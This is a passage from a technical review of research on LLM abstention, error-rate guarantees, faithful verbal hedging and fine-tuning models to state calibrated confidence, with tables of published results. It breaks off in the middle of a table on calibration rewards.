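An abstention rate that stays flat across thresholds doesn't prove that a model isn't applying the rule. A model that estimated a less than 50% chance of being right for nearly all its answers would decline them at every threshold. Those estimates would be far too low, since calibrated P(True) exceeded 50% for 46% of the answers. Stronger evidence is that, without the reply line, the models declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model. A fixed estimate of the chance of being right can't justify this pattern, although the threshold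 in the prompt could have changed the estimate.

Moon also tested whether models could apply the threshold when told the probability that their answer was correct. The prompt showed a model its own answer and this probability, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. A model whose abstention changed only gradually around the right threshold would have scored about 0.2. Two larger models did better (Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31), but their abstention on real questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

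These are small models by current standards. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar pattern in GPT-5 mini, a commercial model. (Their appendix gives the access name of GPT-5.5 instead, so the model's identity is somewhat uncertain.) Their prompt announced points for each outcome. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one costs b and "I don't know" earns c, answering pays when

p > (b + c)/(a + b).

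With a = b = 1, raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 raises this threshold from 60% to 90%. The table shows the share of PopQA questions that the model answered. Both prompts also asked the model to state its confidence, and the full prompt added five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold it implies | Answered, points only | Answered, full prompt |
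|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 84.8% | – |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, but raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 made little further difference. An extreme penalty for wrong answers also had little effect. With a penalty of 100 points and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet under the points-only prompt, 42.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% when the penalty was 1 point.

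An extreme reward for abstaining did reduce the share of wrong answers, which fell to 28.5% with a 40-point reward and a 1-point penalty. But abstaining then earned far more than a right answer, so the model should have declined every question. It still gave about two-thirds of its right answers.

With the reward at 0.4, GPT-5 mini earned an average of 0.34 points per question under the full prompt. It would have earned 0.40 by always saying "I don't know".

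### Prompted abstention against an outside rule

A prompt can still be useful if the model declines the right questions, even when it doesn't follow the threshold. Zong and colleagues tested this on the 14,267 questions of PopQA by requiring the model to give a best guess after every "I don't know", to see which answer it had withheld. They compared the full prompt, at a reward of 0.4, with an outside rule that took answers from a prompt without points or principles and accepted those with the highest stated confidence. They set the rule's cut-off so that both methods answered the same number of questions.

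The following table converts their published rates into approximate counts per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Method | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Outside rule | 382 | 182 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini | Full prompt | 364 | 200 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Outside rule | 473 | 233 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Full prompt | 479 | 227 | 66 |
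| Llama 3 8B | Outside rule | 192 | 255 | 108 |
| Llama 3 8B | Full prompt | 217 | 230 | 53 |

The outside rule did better for GPT-5 mini, the full prompt did better for Llama, and the two did nearly equally well for Gemini. Zong and colleagues report that the full prompt improves the quality of abstention, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, by 28.7% on average. Most of that gain comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest model, whose score rose by 78%. Gemini's score rose by 16%, and GPT-5 mini's fell by about 8%.

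Llama also gave different candidate answers under the two prompts. About 30% were right under the prompt for the outside rule and about 27% under the full prompt. This explains part of the drop in right answers withheld, although Llama also showed more right answers in total under the full prompt.

An outside rule based on token probability did worse than both methods for Llama, the only model whose token probabilities the researchers could measure. They didn't test answer agreement, semantic entropy or a combined score. So the full prompt did better than a weak implicit signal in one model, but we don't know how it would compare with a good combined score.

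Asking a model for its confidence affected how often it answered, even when no outside rule used that confidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions under the full prompt, but only 25% when the prompt left out that request. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had even less predictable effects, with GPT-5 mini answering 29% of questions, Gemini 70% and Llama 0.2%.

The prompt also couldn't make up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a much harder set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini answered 74% of questions under the full prompt and got 87% of those answers wrong. With the outside rule at the same coverage, 85% were wrong.

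Moon compared prompted abstention with an outside rule that could adapt to the threshold t. The prompt included the reply line, and the outside rule accepted an answer only if calibrated P(True) exceeded t. The table shows average points over the 12 models, on a scale where always abstaining earns 0.

| Threshold | Prompt: answered | Prompt: accuracy | Prompt: points | Outside rule: answered | Outside rule: accuracy | Outside rule: points |
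|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | +0.05 | 46% | 71% | +0.18 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | +0.03 | 17% | 82% | +0.05 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | −0.05 | 4% | 89% | +0.01 |

At a threshold of 50%, the outside rule was clearly better than the prompt. When the models had to answer every question, they got about 47 of every 100 right. Users would see roughly 6 of those right answers and 1 wrong one with the prompt, compared with about 33 right and 13 wrong with the outside rule. The outside rule's result is better if a wrong answer loses only one point. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

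The outside rule did better mainly because it answered a suitable number of questions. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, the answers P(True) picked were slightly more accurate, but the difference could again have been chance. So an outside rule fixed excessive abstention in these models, but the experiment didn't show that it chose questions better than the model did. A combined score might improve the choice, but the experiment didn't include one.

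The comparison also favours the outside rule because it was calibrated on questions from the same sets as the test, although no question's own label affected its score. This advantage can disappear when the questions change, as it did in the transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Many developers would rather limit the share of wrong answers than assign a penalty to each one. A cut-off that produces 8% errors on the calibration questions may produce more in use, because the calibration result depends partly on chance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) allow for this with an upper confidence bound on the error rate.

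For each possible cut-off, their method counts the accepted calibration answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, k. One version of the bound is

k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n),

where γ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher than the bound. The method then picks the loosest cut-off with a bound no higher than the developer's limit. If no cut-off qualifies, it reports that it can't meet the limit.

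Suppose a cut-off accepts 500 calibration answers and 40 are wrong, an observed error rate of 8%. With γ = 0.05, the bound is 13.5%, while the more exact Clopper–Pearson bound is about 10.3%. Both exceed a 10% limit. Testing many cut-offs makes a lucky result more likely, so the proof divides the total allowed chance of failure by the number of cut-offs. With 100 cut-offs, the two bounds rise to 16.7% and about 13%.

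The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The calibration questions and future questions come from the same distribution.
- The model and its settings stay the same.
- The labels correctly identify wrong answers.
- The developer chooses the list of possible cut-offs before seeing the calibration results.

The limit applies to the average over all accepted answers, so errors can still be much more common on some topics. The limit may also not hold if users ask unanswerable questions and the calibration set contains none. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests abstention on such questions, and according to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on them.

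Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open models, using semantic entropy from ten samples per question. They split the questions into calibration and test halves in 100 different ways. The table shows results for four of the models on TriviaQA, with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Answered at a 5% limit | Splits with no valid cut-off at 5% | Answered at a 10% limit |
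|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 of 100 | 51.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 of 100 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |

At the 10% limit, the average error rate stayed below 10% for all seven models. This was easy in some cases, since Qwen2.5 14B already met the limit without abstaining. The researchers also used a loose standard for correctness, accepting any answer with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the reference. An answer could meet that standard and still differ from the reference in one important detail.

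The algorithm they describe for their experiments also differs from the one in their main proof. It tries every score in the calibration set as a cut-off without dividing the allowed chance of failure among them. They justify this by citing a method that tests cut-offs in a fixed order, but that method must stop at the first failure and their algorithm continues, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. On CommonsenseQA, another question set, the algorithm found a valid cut-off for Vicuna 13B at the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. A few lucky splits could produce this even with a valid method, but it is also what one would expect from trying many cut-offs without a correction.

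Replacing semantic entropy with a combined score would raise coverage at the same error limit, possibly by a lot, but it wouldn't strengthen the guarantee, which holds for any score, even an uninformative one. In the earlier bell-curve model, two signals each have an AUROC of 0.71. Suppose 70% of answers are right and the limit is 10% errors. Ignoring the margin for chance variation in the calibration data, the system can answer 17% of questions using one signal alone. With the best combination, it can answer 25% if the signals have a correlation of 0.5, and 39% if they are uncorrelated. These combinations have AUROCs of only 0.74 and 0.79, so a modest gain in discrimination can more than double coverage when the limit is strict.

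### Using a prompt and an outside rule together

Requiring an answer to pass both the model's own decision and an outside rule lets fewer wrong answers through but withholds more right ones. The benefit depends on how much the two filters overlap. Under the full prompt, GPT-5 mini showed 81% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones. Adding an equally selective outside rule would change nothing if it blocked exactly the same answers. If its decisions were unrelated to the model's, the two together would show 65% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. The error rate among the answers shown would fall from 36% to 20%, but coverage would fall from 56% to 37%.

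Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. An outside rule based on stated confidence is therefore likely to overlap heavily with the model's own decision about whether to answer. Answer agreement or a combined score might work better alongside a prompt, but none of these three studies tests this prediction.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Zong and colleagues, who applied a cut-off on stated confidence to GPT-5 mini's answers under three prompts. They used the same type of bound as Dong and Shinnou, with the correction for trying many cut-offs. They calibrated on 20% of the PopQA questions and tested on the rest.

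| Limit on errors | Points, no reward for abstaining | Points, with reward | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% answered | 25% answered | 16% answered |
| 30% | 43% answered | 44% answered | 43% answered |
| 40% | 60% answered | 61% answered | 58% answered |

The full prompt didn't let the system answer more questions at any of these limits. At the 20% limit, the cut-off for answering was a stated confidence of 94% under the full prompt and 88% under the prompt with points and a reward, so a developer who changes the prompt has to recalibrate the outside rule.

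This experiment doesn't apply the two filters in sequence. When the model said "I don't know", the researchers used its best guess, so the outside rule could accept an answer that the model had declined. Under the same full prompt, the model answered 56% of questions with 36% errors, while the outside rule at the 40% limit answered 58% with 34% errors. At the 30% limit, the outside rule would have earned about 0.45 points per question under the announced scoring, compared with 0.34 for the model's own decisions and 0.40 for always abstaining.

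Moon likewise applied the outside rule to answers from a prompt that forbade abstention, and Dong and Shinnou didn't vary the prompt. None of the three studies compares using a prompt and an outside rule in sequence with using either alone, and none uses a score that combines stated confidence with an implicit signal. A fair test would compare the sequence with a stricter outside rule at the same coverage, because any useful filter lowers the error rate if the system can answer fewer questions.

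## Does the combination make the model's own words more honest?

A rule outside the model that decides when to abstain doesn't change the wording of the model's answers. To be honest in the sense of being faithful, a model should hedge when its sampled answers disagree and answer plainly when they agree.

### Scoring a hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a measure. They treat a response as a list of assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. *Decisiveness* is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion, judging only by its wording. *Confidence* is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict it. A second language model acts as judge for both. The faithfulness of a response with n assertions is

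F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

In one of their examples, a response states plainly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then gives 1961 as his birth year with a hedge. Suppose no sample contradicts the first assertion, so its gap is 0, and the hedge leads a reader to give the birth year a 50% chance. If ten of the 20 samples contradict 1961, confidence in the year is also 0.5, so its gap is 0 and the response scores 1. If only two contradict it, confidence is 0.9, the gap is 0.4, and the response scores 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. Stating the year plainly would then have scored 0.95. The measure therefore penalises needless hedges as well as missing ones.

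A simple average of these scores is misleadingly high for models whose samples rarely disagree. A model that never hedges scores its average confidence, which might be 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the responses into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average the bins. On the resulting measure, cMFG, a model that never hedges scores 0.5 and a perfectly faithful one scores 1.

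But a score above 0.5 doesn't show that the hedges follow the model's confidence. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every assertion has the same decisiveness c, then by this report's own calculation

cMFG = 1 − (c² + (1 − c)²)/2.

A model with constant decisiveness has a cMFG score of 0.59 if that level is 0.9, 0.71 if it is 0.7, and 0.75 if it is 0.5. A model that attached the same "maybe" to every answer would therefore match or beat every cMFG result in this section, but its hedges would not help the user decide which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues write that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5, but this is true only if the model picks between the two extremes; a level drawn evenly from the whole range scores 0.67. To show that hedges carry information, a study also has to report how decisiveness and confidence vary together from answer to answer.

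### What prompts achieve without samples

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, but adding four worked examples lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4 did best with the examples, at 0.63. On Natural Questions, no model scored above 0.59 with any prompt.

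Even the score of 0.70 is no higher than a constant decisiveness of 0.72 would get. The researchers also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of their best cases and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged on some answers they gave consistently and stated others without hedging even though they varied.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request for hedges, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the judge changed. Liu and colleagues found that scores from the 2024 setup correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of hedged answers, compared with 0.67 for their own.

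They then tried to do better with instructions modelled on metacognition, people's awareness of their own thinking. One language model writes a system instruction for another, describing it as precisely aware of its internal uncertainty and listing hedges it might use. The prompt contains no samples. To find out how much the description mattered, the researchers also tested instructions that had the hedging examples but not the description. The table shows cMFG on PopQA, with ranges where instructions written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different results.

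| Model | Simple request to hedge | With hedging examples | With examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive description helped every model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is crucial, but the hedging examples alone produced at least half of each gain, and about three-quarters for Llama. A model that sounded 50% sure of everything would score exactly 0.75, which is the best score in the table. The main experiments measured these prompts by cMFG and accuracy, so they can't rule out that the prompts mostly made the models hedge more rather than hedge in the right places. Human annotators preferred the new responses to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. That is a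 good sign for users, though people may well prefer a cautious tone whether or not it matches the samples.

The choice of implicit signal matters too, because whether a model's words match "its uncertainty" always depends on how that uncertainty is measured. Liu and colleagues report that a method called SAR, designed to estimate correctness better, cut GPT-4o-Mini's cMFG on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13, and they take this as evidence that calibration to the facts can harm faithfulness. But SAR computes an uncertainty score from token probabilities and samples without changing the response. The drop probably means that the same wording matched SAR's score less well, not that the model had become less honest. The researchers chose sample agreement for their main experiments partly because other measures matched the models' wording poorly.

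All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, still describe language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty, although they cite studies in which reasoning models did better. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the question in the chain of thought, prompting the model to hedge as it reasons. These hedges can inform users only if users see the reasoning or the final answer also expresses the doubt.

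### Putting the samples back into the prompt

The prompts so far ask the model to estimate its uncertainty unaided. A developer can instead sample several answers to the question, paste them into a new prompt, and ask the model to write a response that takes them into account. The implicit measure of uncertainty then shapes the text itself instead of going into a formula. If seven of ten sampled answers are Paris and three are Marseille, the model can write that it is about 70% sure of Paris but that the answer might be Marseille.

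Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues at Apple compared the two approaches in *SelfReflect* (2025). They asked models to describe the range of answers they might give, which is harder than adding one hedge to one answer. To score a description, they took a fresh answer from the model and blanked out one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901". A judge model predicted the missing word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the description contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them across many words, answers and questions, so lower is better.

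The score picked the better of two descriptions in 99% of cases when one was good and the other contained altered facts, and in 93% when the weaker one was accurate but left out some possibilities. Its agreement with the majority view of human raters was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.72 between individual raters.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions. The next table shows six of them, with scores in thousandths. In the second column, the model reasons about the possible answers and then summarises them, without seeing any samples. Qwen3 32B and QwQ 32B are reasoning models.

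| Model | Ordinary answer | Reasoned summary, no samples | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 101 | 88 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | 96 | 86 | 85 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 91 | 90 |

Without samples, asking these models to describe their uncertainty generally made the result less faithful than their ordinary answer. Three of the smaller models improved by one or two points, but none of the large ones did. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that no method without samples beat the ordinary answer. With ten samples in the prompt, 18 of the 20 models beat their ordinary answers.

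The gains look small partly because the ordinary answer is a strong baseline. For 71% of the questions, Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time, so a plain answer already describes its samples correctly. Qwen2.5 72B scored 88, close to the 90 scored by people who summarised its samples by hand for the same questions.

Qwen2.5 72B's unaided summaries listed more than one answer 85% of the time when its samples disagreed and 67% of the time when they all agreed (both rates calculated from the published shares). Kirchhof and colleagues call listing several answers nearly independent of whether the samples disagree. The summaries do seem to reflect the model's uncertainty to some extent, but not nearly enough for a reader to rely on them. They also named alternatives that the model would rarely have given as answers. This may be why reasoning models can get better at stating a level of confidence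 and still fail at these summaries, since a model can detect its own uncertainty without being able to identify the other answers it would have given.

Generating a response with ten samples fed back took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. A small set of samples can also miss real alternatives. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from 35% of sets of ten and 12% of sets of 20, so a summary can describe the samples accurately and still understate the model's uncertainty.

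### A multiple-choice question made from samples

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Tokyo, also puts samples back into the prompt, but uses them to build a multiple-choice question. A small language model groups the original model's most likely answer and eight further samples by compatible meaning. Each group becomes an option, along with "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the original model assigns to the letter of the option containing its most likely answer. For the cancer drug sotorasib, the options would be KRAS G12C, KRAS G12D and none of the above. If the model's most likely answer was G12C and it gave that option's letter a probability of 0.75, the score would be 0.75.

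This combined score is unusual because the model weighs the samples itself, instead of a formula averaging them with its stated confidence. The score separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The table gives AUROC for three of the seven models.

| Questions | Model | Full method | Samples not grouped | No samples, equivalent to P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
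| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.886 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.930 | 0.914 | 0.737 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.850 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3 14B | 0.853 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma 3 12B | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.609 |

Grouping mattered because options with the same meaning would otherwise split the model's probability between them. Without grouping, the method did worse than P(True) for Qwen2.5 32B on both question sets. The full method also had the lowest Brier score for every model on both sets. Cao and colleagues compared it with twelve other methods, but not with BSDetector, so the results don't show whether letting the model weigh its samples works better than averaging two scores.

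None of this changes the wording of the first answer, and the score affects what the user reads only if a developer displays it or uses it to write a hedge. Even then, the hedge might not be faithful. If the model answers G12C in four of five samples but gives it a probability of 0.97 when shown the options, a hedge based on that score would understate how often the model gives another answer. The hedge might be more accurate about whether G12C is correct, but Cao and colleagues tested only for correctness, not for agreement with the samples.

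### Whose honesty is it?

Putting samples into the prompt makes the response more faithful. People disagree about whether this makes the model itself more honest or only the system built around it.

One view is that honesty concerns what the user is told. Yona, Geva and Matias take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A user can act on this without knowing how the model arrived at it. By that definition, a hedge based on ten samples is as good as one the model produces unaided, and probably better. Similarly, Kirchhof and colleagues explain in a footnote that by a model "being honest" they mean only that it summarises the answers it could give if sampled repeatedly. People also rely on outside records to describe themselves, and a witness who checks an old diary before testifying is no less honest for it.

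The opposing view is that honesty means reporting one's own state, and a model that reads ten printed answers is describing a document instead. *SelfReflect* gives this view some support. To validate their score, the researchers had a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write good descriptions of samples from Qwen2.5 7B, and human readers could summarise samples too. Writing a faithful description therefore doesn't require access to the state it describes. Models that did well with samples also failed on the same questions without them, so the improvement depended on having the samples in the prompt. In the terms of Li and colleagues' survey, the samples stand in for the model's self-knowledge, and the model supplies only the self-expression.

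Yona, Geva and Matias take this worry seriously, even though their definition is behavioural. They warn that a model could learn the style of faithful hedging from shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Obscure questions tend to produce varied samples, so such a model could score well on faithfulness without detecting anything about its own state. The remedies they list include testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, and concept injection, in which researchers plant a known idea in the hidden states and check whether the model reports it.

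A similar experiment could separate the two explanations when samples are in the prompt. Researchers could show a model another model's samples, labelled as its own, on questions where the two models' answers vary in different ways. If its hedges completely followed the samples it was shown, the model would be contributing only the wording. If they also partly reflected its own samples, which it was not shown, it would also be drawing on information about itself. Neither *SelfReflect* nor *MetaFaith* includes this test.

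Requiring a model to report "its own state" also assumes that it has only one state to report. Kumaran's results suggest that stated confidence mainly reflects commitment. If so, a model that says it is sure might be accurately reporting that it will stick to its answer, even though fresh samples would often give a different one. Its statement would then fail a test of faithfulness to samples but pass one based on commitment.

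The behavioural view seems right for someone reading a single answer, who needs an accurate hedge, whatever its origin. The origin matters when nobody has taken samples. An AI agent makes many small judgments during a long task, and sampling each one repeatedly would take a lot of compute. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that such agents need to recognise their own uncertainty to decide when to search for information and whether to trust what they find. A model that can express its uncertainty only after someone else has measured it won't do so unprompted in the middle of a task. This is a reason to try to train models to express uncertainty faithfully, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does by fine-tuning on hedged responses.

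In the meantime, a system could avoid much of the dispute by saying how it arrived at its stated confidence. "I answered this ten times and said Paris in seven of them" is accurate on either view, because it only reports a measurement. "I feel about 70% sure" gives the same number but suggests a kind of self-knowledge that the experiments haven't found.

### Faithful but wrong

A model that gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples without hedging has a faithfulness of 1. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. Liu and colleagues found that, for 13 of their 16 models, faithfulness (measured by cMFG) tended to be higher on datasets where sample agreement was less well calibrated to correctness, although most of these correlations were weak.

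The argument for faithful hedging is that it lets a model give uncertain answers it would otherwise withhold. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. If the model hedges instead, the user gets all the right answers, and the model marks the wrong answers it is unsure of as guesses.

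This works only if users can make use of a guess. When answers all carry the same 60% hedge, users can't tell from the wording which are wrong, so those who can't check the answers get the same errors with a warning. That warning is accurate only if about 60% of the answers are correct, which faithfulness doesn't ensure.

When agreement between a model's samples differs from its accuracy, one number can't be both faithful and calibrated. Suppose a model gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. "I'm 90% sure" would be faithful to the samples, but "There's a 60% chance this is right" would be better advice. A developer who calibrates the number before displaying it chooses reliability over faithfulness. The response could instead give both figures and explain that the model usually gives this answer but that such answers are often wrong.

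## Can the implicit signal be trained into what the model says?

Because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, a developer might do it only during training and teach the model to state the uncertainty measured from the samples. The trained model then gives one answer with a stated confidence, which adds only a few tokens.

### From samples to stated confidence

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, did this in three steps:

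1. The model answered each of 20,000 training questions 100 times, and the researchers computed the share of samples that gave each answer.
2. They used isotonic regression to convert each share into the chance that such an answer is right.
3. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on its own answers, each followed by one of five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

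Suppose a model answers B in 80 of 100 samples, and answers that appear in 80% of samples are right 65% of the time. The fourth of the five phrases, "high confidence", covers 60% to 80%, so the model trains on "B" followed by that phrase.

The table shows AUROC on new questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations.

| Questions | Model | Stated, before training | Semantic clustering, 20 samples | Stated, after training |
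|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Ministral 8B | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
| SocialIQA | Ministral 8B | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 |
| SocialIQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 |

The trained models did better with one answer than the sampling method did with 20. A model that had only learned to predict agreement between answers shouldn't beat a direct measure of that agreement, so something else must have contributed. The researchers reduced every method's scores to five levels, which probably lowered the sampling method's performance. They also used the answer key to decide which answers to train on, so the models could have learned something about correctness as well as agreement.

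The training reduced accuracy. Llama got 61.3% of the MMLU questions right when simply asked for its confidence and 53.2% after training. In the other three cases, accuracy fell by 1 to 4 percentage points.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, applied a similar procedure to larger models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and trained them to state their confidence as a number. GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, with almost no change in accuracy. After training on all three datasets, its AUROC also rose by 0.04 to 0.06 on medical, legal and common-misconception questions it had not trained on. But its calibration error on the misconception questions rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

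The skill was also narrow. Training the model to state a number didn't make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it to choose didn't improve the numbers it stated. If the model had learned a general way to detect its own consistency, one would expect it to improve at both tasks.

### Training on agreement or on correctness

Steyvers and colleagues compared training on the raw agreement figure with training on the accuracy that corresponds to it. For GPT-4.1 mini, the AUROC was nearly the same either way, because converting agreement to accuracy hardly changes the order of the targets. But the calibration error was 0.23 to 0.40 with raw agreement and 0.04 to 0.08 with the conversion. The choice of target therefore trades faithfulness to the agreement figure against calibration.

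Training on correctness teaches a different ranking. Suppose a model gives one answer in nine of ten samples and another in the tenth, and both are wrong. Suppose also that answers with 90% agreement are right 70% of the time.

| Training target | Value for this question |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% |
| Agreement converted to accuracy | 70% |
| Share of samples that are right | 0% |

The bottom row uses the answer to this particular question. To learn it, the model must detect signs of error that don't appear in its samples, which is possible only if its hidden states contain those signs.

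### A planned failure and an unplanned rescue

Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on the share of sampled answers that were correct, although the paper calls this share self-consistency. He registered his hypotheses and a decision rule before collecting evaluation data. One hypothesis was that training would raise the AUROC of stated confidence on new questions, and another concerned ranking among questions of similar difficulty.

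He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set each question's target confidence on a scale from 5% if no sample was right to 95% if all ten were. He tested the model on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions and 498 from MMLU. He planned to keep only training questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

That filter left 1,107 questions, and all ten samples were right on 963 of them. About 87% of the training examples therefore had a target of 95%, and a model could fit them well by always stating 95%. After training, Gemma gave near-maximum confidence on 98% of the test questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rule, this result meant the project should stop.

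Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 that the model had got wrong in every sample. AUROC rose to 0.774. The model stated 95% confidence for about half of the test questions and got 77% of those right. It stated 5% for nearly all the others and got 22% right. When he shuffled the targets among the training questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the fine-tuning and the answer format alone can't explain the improvement.

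A post-hoc result deserves less trust because a researcher can try many changes and report the one that works. But Cacioli reports one change, with a reason that follows from the training data, and the effect is large. The paper's central estimate of the gain is 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), although the two AUROCs differ by 0.220, and Cacioli doesn't explain the mismatch. This is fairly strong evidence that the second training run worked on these questions, but it involved one small model and one random seed. The results from Hager and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues are better evidence that this kind of training works in general.

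The model may just have learned to recognise the kinds of questions it usually gets right, since training didn't reliably improve the ranking among questions of similar difficulty. A linear probe trained on the same 2,000 questions had an AUROC of 0.805 on the original model's answers. A developer with access to the hidden states could therefore have had a slightly better signal without losing 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. Training on wrong answers probably wasn't the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because the filtered run lost just as much.

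Cacioli estimates that the trained statement keeps 77.5% of the discrimination of ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were correct, which requires knowing the answers. The estimate also measures AUROC from zero, although chance is 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the statement keeps about 55%.

After training on trivia, the model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a surprisingly large gain. The trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, and only 66 of the shuffled control's 498 responses could be read as answers. The gain may have more to do with format than with knowledge or confidence.

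### Why the right reward favours honest numbers

A developer can also train stated confidence without sampling to compute a target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence q:

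R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
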